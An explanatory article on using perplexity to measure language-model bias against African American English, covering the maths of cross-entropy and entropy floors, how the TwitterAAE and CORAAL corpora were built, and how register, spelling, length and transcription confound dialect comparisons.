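# Perplexity as a Measure of Dialect Bias in Language Models, and the Problem of Comparing Corpora from Different Domains

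## Perplexity, dialect, and the step from a gap to a claim of bias

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, and perplexity is the standard measure of how well it does so. The lower the probability a model gives to the words in a text, the higher its perplexity on that text. Models often have higher perplexity on one dialect of a language than on another, and some researchers report the difference as bias against speakers of the dialect with higher perplexity. Most of this work concerns African American English (AAE), usually in comparison with Standard American English (SAE).

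Inferring dialect bias from a gap in perplexity is harder than it looks, because two corpora in different dialects usually also differ in subject, formality, spelling and length, and any of these can change perplexity.

### What perplexity measures

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, point out that any word breaks down into known pieces this way, down to single letters if necessary. So a model can assign some probability even to a dialect spelling that never occurred in its training data, though that probability may be very small and spread over several tokens.

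The model goes through the text from left to right. At each position it has a probability for everything that could come next, given the tokens so far. The log loss (or surprisal) of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and each further halving adds a bit. Why logarithms? Because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and that product shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens N gives an average, the cross-entropy, which does not grow simply because a text is long. Perplexity then undoes the logarithm:

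perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all N tokens. With logarithms in base 2, perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, which gives the same value.

Suppose a model reads the sentence "She is a teacher", with each word as one token. In this invented example, it gives "She" a probability of 1/16 at the start of the sentence, "is" 1/4 after "She", "a" 1/4 after "She is", and "teacher" 1/16 after "She is a". The log losses are 4, 2, 2 and 4 bits, which average 3, so the perplexity is 2³ = 8. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/8 would have the same perplexity on this sentence.

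Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a language of three color words. A model that gives red, green and blue a probability of one third each has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", but the same model has a perplexity of about 6.6 on "blue blue blue blue red".

Perplexity depends on both the model and the text. The textbook approach is to keep the text the same and vary the model. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them all on the same 1.5 million words from that newspaper. Because the test text was the same, the differences in perplexity must come from the models: 962 for the model that ignored the preceding words, 170 for the one that used one preceding word, and 109 for the one that used two.

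Dialect comparisons instead test one model on two texts, so the difference has to come from the texts or from how closely each resembles the model's training data. That resemblance matters a lot. Jurafsky and Martin also trained simple models on Shakespeare and on the *Journal*, and the sentences that the two sets of models generated had almost nothing in common, although both sources are English. For large neural models, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) name the make-up of the training data as likely one of the strongest drivers of differences between kinds of text in *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code.

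Some text is harder for any model to predict because its source has a higher entropy floor, the average log loss that even a perfect model would incur. The token count N also depends on the tokenizer, so some studies report bits per byte, which is the total log loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

### Dialect, register and domain

The linguist M. A. K. Halliday distinguished dialects, which vary with the user of a language, from registers, which vary with its use. *Language as Purposeful* (Miller, 2017) describes dialect in his theory as depending on speakers' origins and social position. Register depends on what they are doing with the language at the time, so tweets, interviews and news reports are different registers. Halliday remarked that a person could in principle go through life with a single dialect, but not with a single register.

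Dialects mostly offer different ways of saying the same things, while registers differ first of all in what people say. But saying different things also takes different words and constructions, so both kinds of variation change the words on the page, and log loss alone does not identify its cause. Registers also differ in how easily a person or a machine can predict what comes next. Miller places them on a scale from closed to open, with air traffic control and poker-table talk near the closed end and conversation among friends at the open end.

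Particular dialects also become associated with particular registers, because different social groups tend to take part in different activities. Halliday's example was bureaucratic language, which more or less requires the standard dialect. He regarded "a register" as a convenient term for what is really continuous variation, a tension that *Progress and tensions in modelling register as a semantic configuration* discusses. Corpora with the same register label, such as "social media", can therefore still differ in register.

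Researchers who build language models more often speak of domains. Magnusson and colleagues call them "varying distributions of language" and identify them by existing labels in the data, such as the forum a post appeared in or the academic field of a paper. Broadly, the domain of a corpus is the combination of its source, topic, register, period and preparation. Preparation can outweigh the other factors. Magnusson and colleagues report that one model had a perplexity of 14 on the academic papers in one large text collection and 391,171 on scientific preprints in another. The two sets contain overlapping kinds of writing, and Magnusson and colleagues warn that domains can differ because of how the texts were processed after they were written.

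### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect of English with its own grammar, sound patterns and vocabulary. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) reports that AAE has millions of speakers, that not all African Americans speak it, and that not all of its speakers are African American. According to *African American English*, a survey chapter in APiCS Online, some people grow up with it as their native variety and others acquire it as a second one, and it varies by region around a shared core. Some sources call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). Standard American English (SAE) is the variety used in most American schoolbooks and newspapers, and some studies call it White Mainstream English (WME).

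In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, announced that its schools would take account of the dialect that many pupils spoke at home, and newspapers around the world ridiculed the decision. Much of the ridicule rested on the belief that AAE is SAE with errors. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum answers this belief by working through the grammar of AAE and finding rules, some of them quite intricate.

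The best-known case is copula absence. The copula is the verb "be" in its linking and auxiliary uses, and AAE speakers can leave it out in some places. Green, in *African American English / Predicative noun phrases*, gives both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" as AAE, but the verb stays in "I'm happy". According to Pullum, the verb must also stay in the past tense ("I was cool"), under stress, and at the end of a phrase, as in "what color he is". SAE speakers do something similar when they shorten "is" to a single consonant in "He's my brother", and Russian and Arabic speakers also omit the copula under their own rules.

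Habitual "be" is easier to misread. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, and she may well be silent at the moment. APiCS Online gives the example "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which is grammatical because it describes where such pools are generally found. The sentence would be ungrammatical with one particular pool as its subject, because a single pool stays in one place and its being there cannot recur. Anyone who "corrects" "be singing" to "is singing" therefore changes what the sentence means.

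In negative concord, several negative words together express one negation. Pullum's examples include "You ain't goin' to no heaven", which means "You aren't going to any heaven", and "Couldn't nobody say what color he is", which an SAE speaker would begin with "Nobody could".

Written AAE rarely differs from other writing in grammar alone. Jurafsky and Martin quote a tweet: "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" The word "finna", which marks the immediate future, is a dialect feature, and "den" for "then" is a spelling that follows a dialect pronunciation. But "af" and the repeated exclamation marks belong to casual online writing in general, and the dying phone battery is the tweet's topic. A model's log loss on the tweet reflects all of these.

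### The argument from perplexity to prejudice

Blodgett and colleagues built TwitterAAE, a corpus of US tweets sorted by how closely their language aligns with demographic groups. Magnusson and colleagues include it in Paloma as a starting point for measuring disparities between dialects. Suppose that a model has higher perplexity on the African American-aligned tweets than on the white-aligned ones, and that someone concludes from this that the model is biased against speakers of AAE. The full argument would have to go roughly like this:

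1. The model has higher perplexity on corpus A than on corpus B.
2. A and B differ in dialect and in nothing else that matters.
3. So the model predicts the dialect itself less well.
4. Predicting a dialect less well is, or shows, prejudice against its speakers.

The first premise is a measurement that anyone with the model and the two corpora can check. The result depends on choices that Magnusson and colleagues list in their guidelines, such as how much text to sample and how to split documents that are too long for the model.

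The perplexity figures cannot support the premise that the corpora differ only in dialect, because that premise is about the texts. It requires only that no other difference between the corpora affects perplexity. The two corpora have different authors, for instance, which is harmless unless the authors also wrote about different topics or at different lengths. A difference that affects perplexity and varies with dialect is a confounder, because readers can mistake its effect for the effect of dialect.

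Line 3 is an intermediate conclusion supported only by the two lines above it. It is also the argument's first causal claim, that changing only the dialect of a text raises the model's log loss.

The last premise moves from predicting words to treating people, and it could mean either that poor prediction is itself prejudice or that it is a sign of prejudice. On the first reading, the measurement is enough to establish prejudice, and the only remaining dispute is over what the word should cover. The second reading also requires data connecting poor prediction to how the model judges speakers.

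Poor handling of a dialect can also hurt its speakers even if neither reading is true. Blodgett and colleagues tested langid.py, a popular program for identifying the language of a text. It labeled 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as something other than English, against 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. They checked 300 tweets that this program and Twitter's own identifier had classified as non-English, and found only three that were clearly in another language. Anyone who uses such a program to remove foreign-language text before, say, surveying opinions on Twitter would discard more of what AAE speakers wrote. These speakers would get worse service even if no judgment of them were involved.

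### Gap, penalty and prejudice

"Bias" can refer to three separate claims along this route.

A perplexity gap is the measured difference in perplexity between two corpora, whatever its cause. Establishing one requires computing the model's average log loss in the same way on samples from both corpora, with enough text to rule out chance. Gaps are easiest to interpret as ratios, because the ratio of two perplexities is the exponential of the difference in average log loss. A difference of 0.5 in natural-log units multiplies perplexity by about 1.65, whether from 10 to 16.5 or from 100 to 165.

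A dialect penalty is the extra log loss that the dialect form itself causes, for the same message in the same register. The evidence for one is higher log loss on the dialect version of a message than on its standard version, with nothing else changed. Here is the invented model from above again, with "She a teacher" added:

| | "She is a teacher" | "She a teacher" |
|---|---|---|
| She | 1/16, 4 bits | 1/16, 4 bits |
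| is | 1/4, 2 bits | absent |
| a | 1/4, 2 bits | 1/256, 8 bits |
| teacher | 1/16, 4 bits | 1/32, 5 bits |
| Total log loss | 12 bits | 17 bits |
| Average per token | 3 bits | 5.67 bits |
| Perplexity | 8 | about 51 |

The AAE sentence takes five more bits in total, and its perplexity is more than six times as high. Part of that increase comes from dividing by fewer tokens, because the same 17 bits over four tokens instead of three would give a perplexity of about 19. Anyone reporting the size of a penalty therefore has to specify whether it is the total for the message or the average per token.

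The extra loss in the table also falls partly on "teacher", a word that both sentences share. Real models behave this way too. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) ran four small open models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and the same sentence with "himself". The words that differed mattered more than the other words, but they never accounted for the whole shift in perplexity, and on the two grammar tasks they accounted for at most half of it. None of the pairs involved dialect, but the result is a reason to measure a penalty over the whole sentence rather than at the dialect word alone.

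Prejudice means judging or treating speakers worse because of their dialect. If a model rates or treats people less favorably when only their dialect changes, that is evidence of prejudice.

A perplexity gap between corpora, a penalty for dialect, and bias in a model's decisions could in principle each occur without the others. A model could have a large gap between one person's tweets and the same person's job applications, even if both are in the same dialect. It could have a penalty for AAE and show no gap, if the AAE corpus happened to cover more predictable subjects. And a model trained on enough AAE to predict it as well as any other dialect could still choose the applicant who writes SAE when asked which of two to hire.

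## How dialect corpora are built and what else differs between them

The second premise, that dialect is the only important difference between two corpora, depends on how people chose the texts and wrote them down. TwitterAAE and the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) are both public corpora of AAE, but TwitterAAE consists of tweets selected largely by their words, whereas the CORAAL team selected people and recorded their speech.

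### How TwitterAAE sorts tweets

Blodgett and colleagues inferred the dialect of the tweets in TwitterAAE from where people tweeted and what words they used, without asking them which dialect they spoke.

The corpus comes from an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million of these had coordinates inside a US census block group, a small area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents. Filters intended to keep casual conversation removed retweets, tweets with three or more hashtags, messages meant to attract followers, and everything from accounts with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

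The census gives the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in each block group. Averaging the percentages for the block groups where each of a user's tweets was sent produces four numbers, which describe those neighborhoods and only roughly describe the user.

Location alone is a poor guide to dialect, because many people in a mostly Black neighborhood don't speak AAE, and those who do don't use it in every tweet. So Blodgett and colleagues added a model of words. It has four lists of word probabilities, one for each census category, and it treats every word of every tweet as coming from one of the lists. At the start, nobody knows which words belong on which list. The program goes through the corpus hundreds of times and keeps reassigning each word at random, with odds proportional to a weight for each list k. Leaving out a small correction for rare words, the weight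 is:

weight of list k = fₖ × (nₖ + 10 cₖ)

Here fₖ is the word's current share of list k, nₖ is the number of other words in the tweet that are currently on list k, and cₖ is the user's census share for that category. The census figures therefore have the same weight as ten extra words in the tweet, and the average tweet has about nine words.

Suppose someone who tweets from neighborhoods that are half Black and half white writes "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" "Finna" is 20 times as frequent on the African American list as on the white one, and the other six words are currently split evenly between the lists. Then "finna" has a 20/21 chance, or about 95%, of going to the African American list. If "phone" is equally common on both lists, its chance is 50%. Over many passes the lists become more distinct, and each user and each tweet ends up with an inferred share of words from each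 list.

The last step is to apply a threshold for inclusion. Blodgett and colleagues collected all tweets from users with an inferred African American share of at least 80%, excluding users with more than a trace of the inferred Hispanic and Asian shares. This gave 830,000 tweets, and the same rule for the white share gave 7.3 million. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, applied the 80% threshold to single tweets instead. The two rules produce different corpora from the same data because the user-level rule also keeps a qualifying user's tweets that have few dialect features.

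Blodgett and O'Connor hesitate to call the two halves "AAE" and "SAE" because, strictly speaking, the model finds words that correlate with demographics. Later users have been less careful. For example, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data for fairness research, describes the annotation as distinguishing AAE from SAE.

### What selection by words brings in

The word model ignores word order, so it cannot detect grammar directly. "She a teacher" omits "is", but the model counts only the words that are present, and those are common in every dialect. Any word that is more frequent in tweets from Black neighborhoods makes the model more likely to place a tweet in the African American half, whether it is a dialect word, a fashionable spelling or the name of a local musician. The two halves come from the same platform and year, but the procedure does not match their topics or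 tone.

The procedure did find AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, and 30 of them were at least as probable on the African American list as on the others. "Talmbout" ("talking about") was 810 times as probable. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in the African American-aligned corpus as in the white-aligned one.

It also found many nonstandard spellings. Of the words that were at least twice as probable on the African American list, 79.1% were missing from a dictionary of 627,685 words, against 58.2% for the white list. These are shares of distinct word forms, not of the words in a typical tweet. Some of the missing forms record a pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". Blodgett and colleagues regard others, such as "dwn", "dnt" and "axx", as purely orthographic habits of AAE-speaking communities online. Both kinds of spelling can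 raise log loss if they are rare.

Tweets with high scores also tend to be shorter. The mean length was 9.4 tokens overall and 7.1 in the top tenth of the scale. Habitual "be" and two other AAE verb markers were most common in tweets with scores between 70% and 80% and became rarer above that, so a stricter threshold does not necessarily select tweets with more AAE features. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) used 3,000 tweets with scores above 99%, which averaged seven words, and then removed all punctuation, user names and emojis. Comparing the perplexity of these tweets with that of ordinary text would mean comparing short, unpunctuated messages with longer, punctuated ones.

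Length is one difference that is easy to control. Blodgett and O'Connor found that 41.7% of African American-aligned tweets had five tokens or fewer. They sorted African American-aligned and white-aligned tweets into four length groups and tested four language identification programs. The programs did better on the white-aligned tweets in 15 of the 16 comparisons, so length did not fully explain the gap, though the gap's size varied with length. For Twitter's own program, the gap was 19.7 percentage points on the shortest tweets and 0.3 points on tweets of 11 to 15 tokens.

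### From interview to transcript

CORAAL contains over 220 interviews with speakers born between 1888 and 2005, according to ORAAL, the University of Oregon project that publishes it. Its parts come from different places and decades. ORAAL describes the Atlanta speakers as a circle of friends aged 22 to 40, many of whom had moved to the city from elsewhere. It later added 40 speakers from a Detroit study of the 1960s (ORAAL, 2023). Masis, Eggleston and colleagues point out in *Investigating Morphosyntactic Variation in African American English on Twitter* that AAE can vary by style and generation as well as by region, so the dialect itself is not quite the same throughout the corpus.

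People who speak AAE do not use its distinctive grammar in every sentence, and they may use less of it with a stranger. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) therefore uses only the 48 interviews in which an African American interviewer already had a close relationship with the speaker. It samples 100 stretches of five turns each and checks them for five grammatical features, including habitual "be" and copula absence. Even in these interviews, 37 of the stretches had none of the five features. Those stretches may well contain other features of AAE, but the result suggests that average perplexity on CORAAL could hide a dialect penalty, because the sentences without AAE grammar would dilute a large penalty on the sentences with it.

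Transcribers then turn the speech into text. *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018) tells them to use standard spelling and capitals, to keep differences of grammar such as "was" for "were", and to ignore most differences of pronunciation. They therefore write "talking about" when a speaker says "talmbout", although "talmbout" is one of the strongest signs of AAE in the tweets. Some words, including "finna" and "aight", keep their nonstandard spellings. If a form could reflect either grammar or pronunciation, transcribers tend to use the standard spelling. For example, they write "The boy named Bill" even if they hear no "d", so the transcripts may also lose some dialect grammar.

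The transcripts also contain text that people rarely type, such as "uh", false starts ("I- I- I di- didn't mean to"), square brackets that mark overlapping speech, and codes such as "/RD-SCHOOL-4/" that hide the name of a school. All of this text contributes to the model's log loss, so deleting the codes and brackets changes the perplexity of the corpus even though the dialect is the same.

CORAAL has no SAE half, so researchers who want to measure a perplexity gap have to compare it with other text, which differs from it in more than dialect. The table lists the main confounders, first between the two halves of TwitterAAE and then between CORAAL and newspaper articles.

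| Possible confounder | Two halves of TwitterAAE | CORAAL and newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Unmatched, and selection by words can widen the difference | Everyday life and memories against public events |
| Register | Same platform, but possibly different tone | Spontaneous speech against edited prose |
| Spelling | More nonstandard forms on the African American list | Mostly standard in both |
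| Length | Shorter tweets at the highest African American scores | Conversational turns against whole articles |
| Period | 2013 for both | Interviews from the 1960s onward against whatever years the articles cover |
| Preparation | The same, unless a later user cleans only one half | Transcription marks and redactions in CORAAL only |
| Selection | By neighborhood and vocabulary in both | By community against by publisher |

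### Dialect, register or both?

Topic and length are properties of whole texts, but other confounders appear in the same sentence as the dialect features and can be hard to distinguish from them. It helps to ask whether AAE speakers would keep a feature in another register, and whether speakers of other dialects would use it in the same register.

Habitual "be" is clearly a dialect feature. It occurs in both Blodgett and colleagues' tweet corpus ("I be tripping bruh") and CORAAL interviews, and it is much rarer in white-aligned tweets. "Lol" clearly reflects the medium, since people of all dialects type it in casual messages and a CORAAL transcriber would write "<laugh>" for actual laughter.

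Dialect and register are harder to separate in another tweet from the corpus, "Girl Madison outfit THOE". The missing possessive ending on "Madison" is AAE grammar, and a CORAAL speaker likewise says "father mother house". The capitals add emphasis and belong to the register. "Thoe" is "though", but Blodgett and colleagues noticed that writers who spell it this way often use it as a discourse marker, to comment on what they have just said, rather than to mark a contrast. So this use of the word may belong to the dialect, but the spelling can only appear in a register where people feel free to respell words.

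The spelling "fone" for "phone" does not record a dialect pronunciation the way "den" for "then" does, because "fone" and "phone" sound the same. By that standard, it is casual typing. But one community may still use such a spelling more than another, as with "dwn" and "axx", and then it reflects both the community and the register. Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018) encountered the same mixture when they annotated the grammar of 500 tweets for *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*, and wrote standards for both Twitter-specific and AAE-specific features.

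A program's output does not separate register from dialect either. Blodgett and O'Connor report that langid.py, the language identifier from their earlier study, classified the tweet about the dying phone as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. "Af" and "den" are both everyday words in Danish. In the tweet, "af" comes from the register and "den" from the dialect, and either could have caused the error. The program also classified a tweet that begins "he woke af smart af educated af" as Danish. That tweet has a missing copula but no dialect respelling, and it contains "af" seven times, so the register is the more likely cause.

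### The same dialect in interviews and tweets

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, counted grammatical features of AAE in CORAAL and in about 110,000 tweets from TwitterAAE. They wanted a human baseline for judging the AAE that chatbots write, but their counts also show how the dialect differs between the two corpora. They report rates per 10,000 sentences. Sentences average about 60 characters in CORAAL and about 35 in the tweets, so the table also gives rates per million characters, calculated from the paper's totals.

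| Feature | CORAAL, per 10,000 sentences | TwitterAAE, per 10,000 sentences | CORAAL, per million characters | TwitterAAE, per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 85 | 242 | 142 | 701 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 44 | 50 | 128 |
| Copula absence | 355 | 255 | 593 | 737 |
| Negative concord | 515 | 250 | 861 | 723 |

Copula absence is more common in the interviews when counted per sentence, but more common in the tweets when counted per character. Counting per character also shrinks the difference in negative concord from a factor of two to about a fifth. Only "ain't" and habitual "be" are clearly more frequent in the tweets on both measures.

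The figures for "ain't" are also the most reliable. Dunlap and McCoy's detectors are programs that rely on automatic grammatical analysis. On a small sample of hand-checked CORAAL sentences, the detector for "ain't" made no errors. The one for copula absence was right 96% of the time, which means about 400 errors per 10,000 sentences, more than the 355 missing copulas it detected. The detectors for negative concord and habitual "be" have a similar problem. Dunlap and McCoy did not report checking any detector on tweets.

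Per character, "ain't" is nearly five times as frequent in TwitterAAE's tweets as in CORAAL's interviews. Some of that difference may come from how Blodgett and colleagues selected tweets, since their model can count words like "ain't". If a language model predicted "ain't" poorly, the word would raise its perplexity more on TwitterAAE than on CORAAL, and neither figure could be taken as the penalty for AAE in general.

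### How far register alone moves perplexity

Interviews and tweets differ in content as well as register, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of register. That requires the same content in several registers, with no deliberate change of dialect. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) made such texts for a study on detecting false medical answers, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They took 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write each one in four registers, with a right and a wrong answer in each. They then measured the perplexity of all 4,000 texts under one small open model, Gemma-2-2B-it.

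| Register | Mean perplexity | Median perplexity | The same question in each register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 7.9 | "What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" |
| Patient | 13.1 | 12.5 | "he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it?" (asked about the writer's father) |
| Colloquial | 51.6 | 46.3 | "ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol" |
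| Clinical note | 62.0 | 49.8 | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" |

The highest mean is about seven times the lowest. Going by the medians, the model's loss is roughly 2.7 bits per token higher on a clinical note than on a textbook version. Some of this difference may come from dividing by fewer tokens, as with "She a teacher", because the note leaves out many small, predictable words.

The colloquial version matters most for dialect research. It was written with loose syntax, lowercase letters and fillers such as "lol", which are common in tweets and not specific to AAE, yet mean perplexity rose sixfold. If one set of tweets is more casual than another in these ways, it can have higher perplexity even if both are in the same dialect. The size of the difference is uncertain because a language model wrote all of the versions, and because Mishra and colleagues scored them with a single model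 and so rely only on the order of the four registers.

They also scored the original text of two exam collections. The American-style questions had a mean perplexity of 8.7, and questions from Indian medical entrance exams had a mean of 124.5. When Claude rewrote 100 of the Indian questions in the textbook register, with right and wrong answers, the rewritten versions had a mean of 15.4. This suggests that the high perplexity came from how the questions were written rather than from their medical content. A penalty on Indian English could still explain part of the difference, since the rewriting would also have removed any features of that dialect.

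### Register compared with national variety

*Representations of Language Varieties Are Reliable Given Corpus Similarity Measures* (Dunn, 2021) compares the size of differences between registers with the size of differences between national varieties, including 14 of English. Dunn drew million-word samples from tweets and from web pages in each country, ranked the three-character sequences in each sample by frequency, and calculated how well the rankings of two samples agreed. A score of 1 means identical rankings.

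Pairs of English tweet samples had an average similarity of 0.83 when both came from the same country and 0.80 when they came from different countries. For web pages, the figures were 0.71 and 0.66. But when Dunn compared tweets with web pages from the same country, the averages ranged from 0.43 for Hong Kong to 0.51 for Nigeria. Changing the source therefore lowered similarity by at least 0.2, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for changing the country.

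The measure uses three-character sequences, which vary with topic and spelling as well as register, so the difference it finds between tweets and web pages is one of domain, not only of register. The varieties compared are national, and AAE could differ from SAE by more or less than Australian English does from New Zealand English. The measure also captures similarity between corpora rather than perplexity, though a model trained mostly on web pages would presumably have higher perplexity on text less similar to them.

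*Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (Li, Dunn and Nini, 2022) compared tweets with Wikipedia articles in 60 languages, keeping the country fixed for each language. The two were clearly distinct in every language. The paper also cites authorship research suggesting that two people writing in the same situation usually produce more similar text than one person writing in two situations. If that holds for AAE, an interview and a tweet from the same speaker may differ more than tweets from two speakers, even when only one of the two speakers uses AAE.

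## Why one body of text can be harder to predict for any model

A tweet can have high log loss because the model learned little from tweets like it, or because nobody could have guessed what the author would write next. Perplexity combines these two causes. A short derivation separates them, but one of the resulting quantities cannot be measured directly.

### The entropy floor and the misfit

Think of whatever produced a corpus as a source, which continues a given text with token x with probability p(x). The model gives the same token a probability of q(x). Over a long enough text, each token turns up in proportion to p(x) and has a log loss of −log q(x), so the average is the cross-entropy:

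H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Now write q(x) as p(x) × q(x)/p(x). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the expression splits:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the source, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the context doesn't fully determine the next word. After "She is a", for example, the writer might continue with "teacher" or "nurse". KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model q from the source p, is the extra loss caused by the model's wrong probabilities. It is zero if q equals p everywhere and positive otherwise. Better training can reduce this extra loss but not the entropy. In running text, both terms are averages over all the contexts that the source produces.

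Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, which is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's divergence from the text's true distribution. It therefore equals a perfect model's perplexity (the floor) times a factor for misfit. If a model has a perplexity of 60 on one corpus and 40 on another, the ratio of 1.5 could come entirely from the floors or entirely from misfit. The first corpus could also have a floor twice as high and a misfit factor three quarters as large, in which case the model would fit it better despite its higher perplexity.

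In an invented example, the vocabulary has only eight words. Source A picks each word at random from all eight, and source B picks from just four of them.

| Text from | Probability the model gives each word that can occur | Floor | Misfit | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1/8 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 8 |
| B | 1/7 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits | 7 |

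Suppose each word in corpus A is equally likely to be any of eight words, and each word in corpus B is equally likely to be any of four of those eight. A model with the correct probabilities for each corpus has a perplexity of 8 on A and 4 on B, even though it fits both perfectly. A model that has learned only A gives all eight words equal probability on B too, so its perplexity is 8 on both. But on B it gives half its probability to words that never occur, which adds one bit per word. If it improves slightly and gives each of B's words a probability of 1/7, its perplexity on B falls to 7, lower than on A, although it still fits A perfectly and B imperfectly.

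The presence or absence of a perplexity gap therefore does not establish whether a model fits a dialect poorly. For example, a set of interviews with a small vocabulary has a low floor, like source B, so there could be no gap even if the model predicts the dialect poorly.

### Why the floor is out of reach

A model's log loss on a corpus gives only an upper bound on the corpus's floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, because a better model might achieve a lower loss. Without knowing the floors of two corpora, researchers can't subtract them from the model's losses to compare how poorly it fits each corpus.

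A lower bound is much harder to get. Suppose someone collects 1,000 tweets and no two are the same. The source might have a practically endless supply of possible tweets, or only a hundred million, all equally likely. In either case, a sample of 1,000 would almost never contain a repeat. A hundred million equally likely tweets have an entropy of about 27 bits, so the sample can't establish that the source's entropy is much above 27 bits per tweet. If a model's loss on a nine-token tweet is typically 51 bits, its perplexity is about 50, but the sample alone can't rule out that the lowest achievable perplexity is about 8.

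McAllester and Stratos proved a general version of this in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018). Without assumptions about the source, any high-confidence lower bound on its entropy can grow no faster than the logarithm of the sample size. In the tweet example, ten times as many tweets would add less than seven bits. Anyone who knows English knows that more than a hundred million tweets are possible, but that knowledge comes from outside the sample.

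In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured four open models' log loss on web text as the models received more of the preceding text. The loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. The lowest loss per token that any model could reach therefore depends on how much context a text provides, and even a perfect model would have less context in a tweet than in an article. Magnusson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their benchmark, where short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexity and long threads from the message board 4chan had lower perplexity. They doubt that this has much to do with how well models fit the particular content of the two sites.

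Floors probably also differ between kinds of writing, but the evidence is indirect. Scheibner and colleagues found higher loss on poems than on web text or Wikipedia, but could not tell whether poems are inherently less predictable or just rarer in training data. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, found that loss rises from children's stories to adult fiction to modern poetry. They also had language models divide each text into meaningful chunks, then repeatedly divide those chunks until they reached single words. Children's stories fitted a pattern of two or three chunks per division, fiction four and poetry six. A theoretical entropy calculated from these numbers, without using the loss, came close to the measured loss for each kind of text. This gives some reason to think that the floors really differ, but the two estimates are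 not fully independent because language models also did the dividing.

### Equal training as a substitute

Since nobody can measure the floors, researchers try to make the misfits equal instead. One way is to train two models of the same size and design from scratch, each on the same amount of text from one of the corpora, and to test each on unseen text from its own corpus. The difference in loss is then:

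loss on A − loss on B = (floor of A − floor of B) + (misfit on A − misfit on B)

If equal training makes the misfits about equal, the last bracket is close to zero and the rest estimates the difference between the floors. But equal training may not make the misfits equal, because a corpus with many rare spellings may take more text to learn.

"The same amount" of training text is also ambiguous, since it can mean the same number of tokens or the same amount of content. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) analyzed 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages, with the number of training tokens matched across languages. Perplexity was still higher for agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which build long words out of many separate pieces, than for fusional ones such as Spanish, which pack several meanings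 into one ending. The gap shrank most in another set of models, whose training data was adjusted for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content. Arnett and Bergen concluded that unequal data, rather than word structure, explains the gap.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, dispute this. They object to comparing perplexities from models with different tokenizers and test texts, and to sorting languages into two coarse groups. They also report a p-value of 0.077 for the remaining gap, which is too weak to establish that a gap exists but doesn't show that it is zero.

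Existing models can also serve as a cheaper reference. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models on different text collections and ordered domains by their median perplexity across the six, which they say gives "some sense of the intrinsic difficulty of a domain". The median limits the effect of any one model's unfamiliarity with a domain. For example, the benchmark's extreme perplexity on one set of scientific preprints came from a model trained only on filtered web pages, and models with more varied training data had no such spike. But if all six models had seen little AAE, their median perplexity would overstate its intrinsic difficulty.

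### Which languages are hard to model?

Researchers who compare whole languages ran into the same problem years ago. A model may have higher loss on Finnish than on English because Finnish is less predictable, because the model has learned it less well, or because the Finnish texts cover different topics. Researchers can address the last possibility by comparing translations of the same texts.

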